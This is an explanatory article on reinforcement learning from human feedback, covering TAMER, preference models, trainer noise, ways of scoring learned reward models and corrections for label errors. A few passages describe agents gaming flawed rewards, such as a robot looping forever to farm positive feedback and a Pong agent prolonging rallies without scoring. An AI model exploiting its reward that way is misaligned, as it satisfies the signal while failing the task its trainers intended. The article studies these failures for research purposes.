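# Human feedback as a noisy reward signal: how trainers differ and what this does to agents that learn from them

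## How an agent learns from a trainer's feedback

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward. This is easy for a game with a score, but it is not clear how to write such a rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A rough attempt often produces an agent that collects the reward without doing the job. Learning from human feedback uses people's judgements instead of a written rule. People watch the agent, or recordings of it, and score or compare what they see, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to match their judgements. Developers of large language models use the same idea to shape how those models answer.

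A trainer is anyone who gives an agent feedback, whether by pressing a key while a robot moves or by labelling pairs of chatbot answers for pay. Trainers make mistakes, change their standards over time and disagree with each other, and two trainers with the same instructions can produce agents of very different quality. How this happens depends a good deal on how the agent uses each judgement.

### A robot looking for water

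In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three board, and water is in the top-right corner. The game is a smaller version of the 30-square maze that Knox and Stone (2014) used in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* to study how people teach.

The state is the square the robot stands on. Its actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The environment reward, R, comes from the game itself and is −1 for each move. The episode ends when the robot reaches the water. The shortest route takes four moves, so the best total environment reward for an episode is −4. Bumping into a wall once along that route lowers the total to −5.

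Reinforcement learners maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones may count for less:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ ranges from 0, where only the immediate reward counts, to 1, where a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy. In the start square, with γ = 1 and good play afterwards, "up" has a value of −4 and "left", into the wall, has a value of −5. The immediate reward is −1 for either move, so the difference in value comes entirely from what happens later. An ordinary reinforcement learner needs many attempts to discover this difference, while a person looking at the board sees it immediately.

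### Scoring actions as they happen

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method on that advantage and named it TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent never sees R. TAMER assumes that the trainer carries around some rule H, the human reward function, which attaches a number to each action in each state. Nobody observes H directly, so the agent learns an estimate of it, the reward model Ĥ. At every time step the algorithm runs through a short loop:

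1. For each action open to the agent in the current state, it computes the feedback that Ĥ predicts.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. It reads the feedback h that has come in since the last step. If h is not zero, it subtracts the prediction from h and moves Ĥ a fraction of the way towards closing that gap.

Suppose approval counts as +1, disapproval as −1, and the fraction is 0.2. All predictions start at zero, so the robot's first move is arbitrary. If it goes left, into the wall, and the trainer disapproves, the error is −1 − 0 = −1, and the prediction for "left" in that square drops to −0.2. The other three actions now rank higher, so next time the robot tries one of them. If it goes up and the trainer approves, the prediction for "up" rises to 0.2, and a second approval raises it to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. The algorithm needs no separate rule for exploring, because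 disapproval leads the agent to try another action. Knox and Stone make an exception for actions that the trainer does not know about or whose value the trainer does not know, which the agent has to try some other way.

When no feedback arrives, this version of TAMER does not update Ĥ, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. Realistic tasks have too many states to list in a table, so Ĥ predicts feedback from features of the situation. Each keypress therefore changes the predictions for similar situations too, which speeds up learning but also spreads the trainer's mistakes.

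People take time to react, which matters when the agent moves fast. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain momentum, Knox and Stone had the agent act about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer hits the key, the car has moved on. TAMER therefore treats the delay as a random quantity with a probability density f, and gives each recent step the share of credit

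c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from the end of that step to its beginning, counting backwards from the keypress.

For Mountain Car, the algorithm spreads credit evenly over the period from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds before the keypress, on the assumption that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. If the keypress falls exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The algorithm then averages the features of those steps, weighted by their credit, and uses the result to update Ĥ, its model of the trainer's feedback. The action the trainer meant to judge therefore shares the credit with neighbouring actions that may not deserve any.

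### Why TAMER does not add the feedback up

TAMER acts only on Ĥ, its prediction of the trainer's immediate feedback, as if γ were 0. It does not substitute Ĥ for R and maximise the discounted sum.

A trainer who approves of "up" and disapproves of "left" has already looked ahead. The environment gives the same reward for both moves, so her feedback cannot be an estimate of R. It behaves much more like a value, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) classifies TAMER as treating it that way. Because the feedback already accounts for future consequences, the agent does not need to sum it over later steps. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* supports this view with two psychology experiments, built around training a virtual animal, in which people's feedback fitted a comment on the action better than a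 reward for the learner to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue for the same view in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

Summing rewards can also teach the robot to avoid its goal. Suppose a friendly trainer gives +1 for every move towards the water and only −0.5 for any other move. Going up and then down again earns a total of +0.5, and the robot can repeat this forever. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth is worth about 25, while walking straight to the water is worth just under 4 because the episode and its rewards end on arrival. With these numbers, the best policy avoids the water when γ exceeds roughly 0.82. At γ = 0, the robot takes the +1 each time and arrives in four moves.

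Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. When Knox and Stone had new agents maximise the summed reward from models of 19 Mountain Car trainers, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did so at γ = 0.99. Those trainers had taught agents that ran at γ = 0, and might have behaved differently with another learner. But in the maze, where people trained agents at the discount factor being tested, performance was again best at low γ, and 86.6% of trainers created positive circuits.

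This does not settle how to read feedback in general. When Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start and the task continued, agents learned well at γ = 0.99. If the agent looks ahead, the trainer can also convey where the goal is, whereas at γ = 0 she has to micromanage every step. Some trainers praise an improvement but stop once it has become a habit. COACH, a later algorithm that Zhang and colleagues describe, suits these trainers better because it treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

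### Comparing two behaviours

In the other main approach, the trainer compares clips of the agent's behaviour instead of watching it live and scoring it. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers did not use that pair. The researchers chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

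To learn from such choices one needs a model of how people make them. The usual one goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In the version that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, use, leaving aside a term for short-sightedness, the probability that a trainer prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

where r(A) is the total reward of A by the trainer's own standard, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows without limit she always picks the better one.

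Suppose the robot reaches the water in four moves in run A and six in run B, and the trainer cares only about speed, so r(A) = −4 and r(B) = −6. With β = 1, she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. With β = 0.5 the probability is 0.73, and with β = 5 it is above 0.9999. An agent can learn only the product of β and r from her choices, so a careful trainer with mild preferences can produce the same labels as a sloppy one with strong preferences. Christiano and colleagues leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

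The algorithm then trains the reward model by substituting Ĥ for r in the formula and adjusting Ĥ until the formula's probabilities fit the recorded choices. Each label adds −log P to the loss, where P is the probability the model gave to the trainer's choice. In the example, a vote for A adds 0.13 and a vote for B adds 2.13, so surprising labels change the model most, and some of these labels are errors. Under the formula, errors become very rare when one behaviour is obviously better, but real people still make a few. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the trainer answers at random. At a reward gap of 10, this assumption reduces the loss from a single wrong label from about 10 to about 3.

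Finally, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of Ĥ. Summing is valid because the formula defines reward as additive over a clip. The trainer then compares new clips of the improved policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its usual sense, which is fitting a reward model to people's judgements and then training a policy on that model. Some authors use the name more loosely. *CHARM* (2025), on robot learning, counts critiques, ratings and natural language among its forms. With a language model, the prompt serves as the state, and the trainer compares two answers to it.

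Trainers in these experiments judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Ĥ supplied the feedback for the rest, so the policy was repeatedly trained on any error in Ĥ. This is why it matters to collect fresh labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

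### Four ways in which trainers differ

Suppose two trainers watch the robot move right from the start square, and one approves while the other disapproves. The reward model receives a +1 and a −1, but no information about why the trainers gave them. The disagreement could have at least four quite different causes.

Random slips, such as hitting the wrong key, are within-trainer noise. A trainer who makes one will probably answer differently if asked again, so further labels help. The Advise algorithm, which Zhang and colleagues describe, quantifies this with a consistency parameter C, the probability that a trainer's label for an action is correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is a good one is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). With C = 0.8, a lead of one label gives a probability of 0.8, and a lead of two gives 0.94. With C = 0.5, the probability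 stays at 0.5 however many labels the trainer gives.

Trainers may also agree about a move but use the scale differently. On a ten-point scale, a generous trainer might give 9 for progress towards the water and 6 for bumping into a wall, while a strict one gives 5 and 2. Either trainer alone would produce the same TAMER policy, since the policy depends only on which action ranks highest. But if their ratings are pooled, and the generous trainer saw mostly bumps while the strict one saw mostly progress, the model will rate bumps above progress. Such differences are common. When Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10, some used only four of the numbers and others used all ten. Comparisons avoid the problem, and a plain thumbs-up or thumbs-down reduces it. Yu, Aronson and colleagues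 (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, acknowledge that a two-option scale can reduce noise, but note that it also discards how strongly the trainer felt.

Trainers who want exactly the same thing can still use different feedback strategies. Georgiou and colleagues define a strategy as the factors a trainer considers when she decides on a score, and how she weighs them. In their card game, some people gave a wrong answer credit for the correct cards in it, and others for how closely it followed the rules. On the board, one trainer might approve of every step towards the water and another only of the arrival. Both are consistent, and both want the robot to reach the water quickly. But a TAMER agent with a simple table learns only about the last move from the second trainer. More feedback of the same kind won't teach it about the earlier moves, whereas a learner with a high γ could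 learn them by working backwards from the goal, if the task continues after arrival.

Some trainers also want different things. Suppose one wants the robot to inspect all nine squares before it stops at the water. She will disapprove of the direct route, correctly by her own standard. The robot that best does what she wants takes eight moves and scores −8, so it seems badly taught if judged by environment reward. The more carefully she labels, the more reliably the robot will score −8. Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's labels, and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that this can suppress minority preferences where people's values conflict.

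## Measuring a trainer's feedback by total environment reward

If two people each train a robot to fetch water, an obvious way to compare their teaching is to see how well the robots do. Knox and Stone did this in 2009 with the first TAMER agents. They explained the environment reward, R, to the trainers and asked them to train an agent to earn as much of it as possible per episode. They never showed R to the agents and told the trainers nothing about the learning algorithm. They then graded each agent by the R it had collected. They could not realistically grade against H, the trainer's own reward function, because nobody can observe it.

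### From feedback to a score

Let π be the policy that the agent learns from Ĥ. Its total environment reward is

J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T]

where T is the last step of the episode. The E stands for an average over everything random, such as the starting position. The trainer affects J only through Ĥ, and Ĥ affects it only through the policy.

Raw totals cannot be compared across tasks. Each step in Mountain Car costs one point, while each cleared line in Tetris earns one. A common solution is to place the agent between a random policy and an expert one:

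normalised score = [J(π) − J(random)] / [J(expert) − J(random)]

On the three-by-three board, a robot that moves at random needs 27 moves on average to reach the water, and an expert needs four. A robot that bumps into a wall once and totals −5 therefore scores (−5 + 27)/(−4 + 27), or 0.96. One that inspects all nine squares and totals −8 scores 0.83. A robot that goes back and forth forever has no finite total until the experimenter limits episode length, and its score then depends on that limit.

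The choice of scale changes how far apart trainers appear. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes a "relative reward", which divides the agent's reward by the best possible reward, or the best possible reward by the agent's when rewards are negative. On that scale the two robots score 4/5 = 0.80 and 4/8 = 0.50, a gap more than twice as wide as before for the same routes.

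The choice of episodes also matters. Knox and Stone summed R over a whole run, including the episodes when the agent was still learning. Suppose one robot takes 20, 4, 4 and 4 moves in its four episodes, and another takes 8 every time. Both runs total −32, but the first robot ends up twice as fast. The run total makes sense if every bad attempt does damage, as it would with a real car. The last episodes are a better measure for someone who only wants the finished policy.

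This measure requires a known R, and the experimenter must have asked the trainer to teach the agent to maximize it. Otherwise the score may reflect a difference in goals, as with the trainer who wants all nine squares inspected. Games with a published score and clear instructions meet these conditions reasonably well, but many tasks people want to teach have no known R.

### Separating trainers from luck

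One run per trainer is not enough to tell whether a good score came from good teaching or from luck. In the 2009 Tetris runs, most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, so most of the agents played with a fixed policy from the sixth game on. Their scores still varied because Tetris pieces are chosen at random, and one game of 809 cleared lines visibly raised the group's average for game nine.

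If each trainer trains at least two agents, the spread can be split into a part due to trainers and a part due to everything else. Suppose three trainers produce these scores:

| Trainer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The differences between runs of the same trainer show how much results vary by chance. The squared distances from each trainer's own mean add up to 200 + 200 + 800 = 1200. Dividing by three, one degree of freedom per trainer, gives a within-trainer variance of 400.

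The three means have a variance of (30² + 0² + 30²)/2 = 900, or 1800 when multiplied by the two runs behind each mean. Some of this is luck as well, since identical trainers would not get identical means. Subtracting the luck and converting back gives a between-trainer variance of

(1800 − 400)/2 = 700

The variance of a single run is then 700 + 400 = 1100, and trainers account for about 64% of it.

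With only three trainers, this share is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 99%, and three identical trainers would produce a pattern at least this strong one time in eight. More runs from the same three people would help only a little, because the estimate of how much trainers differ would still rest on three means.

The within-trainer variance of 400 also includes chance in the game, chance in the learning algorithm, and the trainer's own inconsistency. It may include the effect of practice too, since all three trainers did better on their second run, by about 27 points on average. If practice caused that gain, removing it lowers the within-trainer variance to 67 and raises the trainers' share of the remaining variance to 93%. This is a good reason to discard early runs, and Knox and Stone treated the first Mountain Car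 run and the first two Tetris runs as practice.

They plotted the average for the best five of their 19 Mountain Car trainers against the average for the worst five, which exaggerates the spread. They did not calculate the variance between trainers. They chose the two groups by results over all three runs, but plotted scores from only the second and third. A trainer whose agents got lucky starting positions in those two runs was therefore more likely to be in the top group, and the same luck raised that group's curve.

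If 19 trainers were identical, chance alone would put the top five an average of 1.18 standard errors above the true mean and the bottom five equally far below it, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. The standard error here is that of one trainer's mean. With a within-trainer variance of 400 and three runs each, it is √(400/3), or 11.5 points, so the "best" trainers would beat the "worst" by about 27 points with no difference in skill. Ordinary confidence intervals do not correct for this because they assume that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the scores.

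The trainers in 2009 may well have differed by more than this. A fairer test would group trainers by their results in one run and compare the groups on another. If the trainers were identical, the second run would show no gap on average.

### What the learner adds to the score

Even a reliable difference between trainers has been shown only for the learner they trained. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much the learner can matter. They studied reward functions written by hand or generated by a program, not ones learned from feedback, but graded them in the same way, by using an algorithm to turn each reward function into a policy and measuring that policy's true task score.

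In their task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It earns a point for every time step on which it is not hungry, but it can only eat when it is not thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers generated 5,196 such functions, trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by the true score. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again.

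The rankings of reward functions at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a Kendall's tau of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones. Ignoring ties, the two settings therefore agree on which of two randomly picked reward functions is better about 53 or 54% of the time. One function yielded between 87,000 and 102,000 points at γ = 0.8 but only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

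Changing γ can also change which policy is best under a given reward function, so some reshuffling is expected. But tau was still only 0.11 when the learning rate changed, which does not affect which policy is best. When the researchers switched between four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions written by experts, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These figures come from a single small task, so trainers' rankings may not shuffle to the same degree, but someone who ranks trainers using one algorithm at one setting can't rule out that they do.

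The experts were 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Booth and colleagues gave each of them an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task, then ran every reward function the experts had tried on three standard algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had "overfit", meaning they had discarded a function that scored over 20,000 points more than their final one on at least one of the algorithms. In one case the discarded function collected about 138,000 points and the final one about 1,000. The test counts overfitting rather easily, since a win on any one of the three algorithms is enough, regardless of which algorithm the expert chose.

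Of the 30 experts, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most (83%) had set their numbers by judging how good each situation was in itself, and few considered how the rewards would add up over time. Similarly, an algorithm that sums a TAMER trainer's judgements can produce a low score even if the trainer judged every action correctly.

The comparison also depends on how long the agents train. In Mountain Car, human-trained agents were ahead of an ordinary reinforcement learner for the first five episodes, after which a version of that learner tuned for longer runs caught up. Similarly, an agent whose trainer teaches quickly can lead at first and then be caught by one whose trainer teaches more thoroughly.

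The same Ĥ can earn two very different scores, depending on which agent learns from it. In preference learning, one agent produces the clips for comparison and improves alongside Ĥ. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) froze Ĥ at the end and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They used simulated trainers in HalfCheetah, a running task, and varied how much practice the original agent got, up to eight million steps. More practice made the original agent better but the new agents worse. Their explanation is that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so Ĥ contains little information about how to get from bad running to good. In a smaller two-room task, averaging five reward models removed the failures and left the original agent's score almost unchanged. Researchers who report a trainer's score therefore need to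 state which of the two agents earned it.

A score on one task also doesn't guarantee a similar score on a related one. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for a robot's reward function and checked how well relative reward in one version of a task predicted relative reward in another. The average correlation was 0.44 for steering a car-like robot, 0.48 for a driving simulation and 0.80 for a robot arm serving drinks.

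### Comparing reward functions directly

These problems have led researchers to compare Ĥ with R directly, without using a policy. The simplest way is to compare their parameters, but this can mislead too. In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, a user cares equally about the length and the smoothness of a path, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Estimates of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to those weights, but the first produced the better path in one task and the second did in another.

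Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, also object to grading Ĥ by the policy it produces. The policy can score badly because the learning algorithm failed, even if Ĥ is good, and it can score well despite errors in Ĥ that happen not to matter in the test environment. Suppose the user ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, but the agent learns the ranking A, C, B. It goes to A and gets the highest score. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

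Very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has to account for this. On the board, R is −1 for every move. Adding 1 for each move towards the water and subtracting 1 for each move away from it changes those rewards to 0 and −2, while a bump still gets −1. The four-move route now totals 0 instead of −4, and a six-move route totals −2 instead of −6. Every route to the water gains 4 points, so their order stays the same. This is potential shaping, which in general adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ of the state.

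EPIC removes shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Whatever Φ adds to the first term, the averages take away again. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up reward functions over a sample of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

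D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for opposite ones, so it is not linear in the correlation. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

A small EPIC distance D between two reward functions limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong one. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the reward, K measures how well the sampled transitions cover those that the optimal policies would visit, and γ is the discount factor. This bound is weak in practice. With rewards of +1 and −1, γ = 0.99 and K = 1, it already equals the largest possible loss when D is 0.125.

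In a simulated maze, the measured distances were a better guide to agents' scores than the guarantee was. A reward model trained on a simulated trainer's preferences was 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on it scored −5.57, against −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. A model learned from demonstrations was 0.57 away, and agents trained on it scored −27.3. In a second maze with the wall moved, agents trained on the preference model did better than those trained on the true reward, scoring −5.04 against −6.59. The preference model cannot describe the task better than the true reward does, so this difference must come from how easily the agents learned, or from luck.

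EPIC can't detect errors in a reward function where its sample has no data. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The EPIC distance between the two functions was below 0.0001 when transitions were sampled from an expert's routes, but 0.40 when they were sampled from a mixture of expert and random movement. Agents trained on the faulty function earned a total environment reward of −30.4, which revealed the error without anyone having to choose the right sample.

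Later work tries to improve the sampling and the guarantee. EPIC's formula needs rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from one corner of the board to another. The three-by-three board has 324 combinations of square, move and next square, and at most 36 of them are possible. A learned Ĥ has not been trained on the others, so its values there are close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a distance called DARD that uses transitions closer to what the environment allows. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, find that DARD is still sensitive to missing data, and add averaging terms to cope with small samples. In their experiments, the new distance worked better for identifying reward functions that came from the same agent. A similar distance might show whether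 two sets of labels came from trainers with the same feedback strategy, and it would not need R.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances guaranteed to be small if, and only if, the worst possible loss is small relative to the range between the best and worst policies. They prove that EPIC lacks this property. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. However, STARC needs an estimate of future reward from each state, which can take nearly as much work to compute as training a policy and can have large errors. In a robot-arm simulation, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the estimated distance to the exact opposite of the reward was 1.71,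 so the distances were in the right order but their size was hard to interpret.

STARC distances are hard to interpret even without estimation error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. But its formula takes half the distance between two vectors of length one, which should put unrelated functions closer to 0.71. An Ĥ at a distance of 0.5 has captured almost nothing of R if the first figure is right, but a fair amount if the second is.

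A more basic problem with using these distances for TAMER-style feedback is that they all treat Ĥ as a reward to be summed. Rescaling and shaping cannot turn R into the friendly trainer's feedback of +1 and −0.5, so EPIC would place her some distance from R. Total environment reward gives her the highest possible score for the TAMER agent she trains, and it is the better measure here.

More recent work compares rankings of whole behaviours. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, the reward function ranks the same pairs by their return, and the coefficient is

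(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, Q the number on which they disagree, and X and Y the numbers of ties that occur only in the reward function's ranking or only in the person's. It does not require a known R. But it takes the person's ranking as the truth, so if her judgements contain a systematic error, a reward function that copies the error gets a higher score.

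The coefficient seems useful to people who write reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The rankings also came from one of the researchers.

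Where R is known, the same coefficient can compare Ĥ with R. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) does this for five learning methods on three simulated bodies, and the best method varies by task. PEBBLE, for example, has the highest coefficient on a running task, 0.88, but reaches only 0.35 on a task where a humanoid has to stand. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers the coefficient to training policies, partly because it takes fewer resources and partly because it accounts for all the behaviours, not just the top-ranked ones.

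An agent, however, chooses the behaviour at the top of the ranking. Suppose Ĥ ranks 100 behaviours correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs right, and the coefficient is 0.96. An agent that optimises Ĥ will still choose the worst behaviour, and its low total environment reward will reveal the error.

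## Theory: which feedback errors change what the agent learns

Whether a trainer's errors are random or consistent can matter more than how many she makes. A robot can still learn the right route from a trainer who gets a third of all comparisons wrong at random, if she gives enough labels. But it may not learn the route, even with as many labels, if she makes the same mistake every time it reaches a particular square, even if she makes no others.

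### Random flips

Suppose a trainer prefers behaviour A to behaviour B with probability P, and her finger slips with probability e, which reverses her answer. The record shows a vote for A if she chose A and did not slip, or chose B and did:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

With e = 0.2, a preference rate of 0.7 becomes 0.62. In general, P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½), so errors shrink every preference's distance from one half by the same factor, here 0.6. The preferred option stays the same as long as e is below one half. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this error model for training language models. The error model assumes that e is the same for every comparison.

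An agent that makes a single choice, such as a language model picking one complete answer, can improve even if its reward model only gets the order of the answers right. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that optimising a reward model that ranks every answer correctly yields a better policy than the one training started from, even if the rewards have the wrong size. Their guarantee for noisy labels requires unlimited data and an error rate that does not depend on the answers. With limited data, noisy labels can distort the order as well as the size of the rewards. In their experiment, reward models trained with the usual loss function on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits picked the larger digit 89.8% of the time without added label flips, but 58.3% of the time with 40% of labels flipped.

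The sizes of the rewards are less safe than their order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits the labels is ln(P′/(1 − P′)), and slips shrink large gaps much more than small ones. With e = 0.2:

| True gap | True preference P | Recorded preference P′ | Fitted gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 | 49% |
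| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 1.32 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.7998 | 1.39 | 17% |

Even an infinite gap would come out at 1.39, because the recorded preference cannot exceed 0.8.

This can mislead an agent that adds up rewards. Suppose a trainer compares single moves, always against an ordinary move worth 0. Plan X has one excellent move worth 4 and two ordinary ones, for a total of 4. Plan Y has three decent moves worth 1 each, for a total of 3. The reward model scores X at 1.32 and Y at 3 × 0.57 = 1.71, so the agent picks the worse plan. More labels do not help, because the fit converges to these values even with unlimited data.

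Comparing total outcomes avoids the problem, because the flip formula then preserves the order of the totals. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) analyzes how label errors affect a learner that makes such comparisons, using only which outcome was better and not by how much. Uniform flips multiply its average update by 1 − 2e, so it learns in the right direction but more slowly. People's errors are probably more common when two outcomes are close. Errors with this pattern also preserve the direction, and clear-cut comparisons keep almost their full weight.

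Random flips still cost labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of their learned policy is at most proportional to

(1/(1 − 2e)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. The proof assumes a known e, a simple (log-linear) form of policy, and starting data that covers the relevant features well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also predicts the same scaling with noisy labels as without, but only with more comparisons, and its trend survived in a test where 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones.

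Errors often favour one side. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a separate error rate for each direction. Suppose a trainer never errs when she prefers the left answer, but clicks left by mistake 40% of the time when she prefers the right one. If answer A is always on the left and she prefers it 40% of the time, A gets 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64% of the votes and wrongly ranks above the other answer. If the software shows A on the left only half the time, A's share averages 44%, and the ranking is correct.

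Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which one-sided errors have the same effect as symmetric ones at the average rate. But one of their examples is an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. Shuffling the sides can't cancel that bias, because the annotator favours GPT-4's answer whichever side it appears on.

### Correcting for known error rates

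If e is known, the flip formula can be inverted to recover the original 0.7, since (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7. Chowdhury and colleagues build this correction into the loss function. They multiply the loss for the recorded answer by 1 − e, subtract e times the loss for the opposite answer, and divide the difference by 1 − 2e. On average, the result equals the loss that error-free labels would give.

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, had already done something similar for agents that receive a reward at each step. Suppose a trainer should give +1 for good moves and −1 for bad ones. She gives −1 to 10% of the good moves by mistake, and +1 to 30% of the bad ones. Wang and colleagues replace each recorded reward with a surrogate:

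- for a recorded +1, (0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1)/0.6 = 1.33
- for a recorded −1, (−0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 1)/0.6 = −2

The 0.6 is one minus the two error rates. A good move now earns 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1 on average, and a bad one earns 0.3 × 1.33 − 0.7 × 2 = −1, as intended. Disapproval counts for more than approval because this trainer approves too easily.

For longer scales, the method uses a confusion matrix C, which lists how often each true reward is recorded as each possible value. Multiplying the list of rewards by the inverse of C gives the surrogates. Longer scales need the correction more because errors on them can change which action looks best on average. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) studies errors of this kind. For example, if a keypad records half of all 10s as 1s, an action that always earns a 10 averages 5.5 and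 looks worse than one that always earns a 6. The surrogate for a recorded 10 is 19, which brings the average back to 10.

With surrogate rewards, Q-learning converges to the best policy under its usual conditions. The bound on the data it needs grows by a factor of 1/det(C)², which for the generous trainer is 1/0.6², or about 2.8. As the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, the variance of the surrogates grows without limit.

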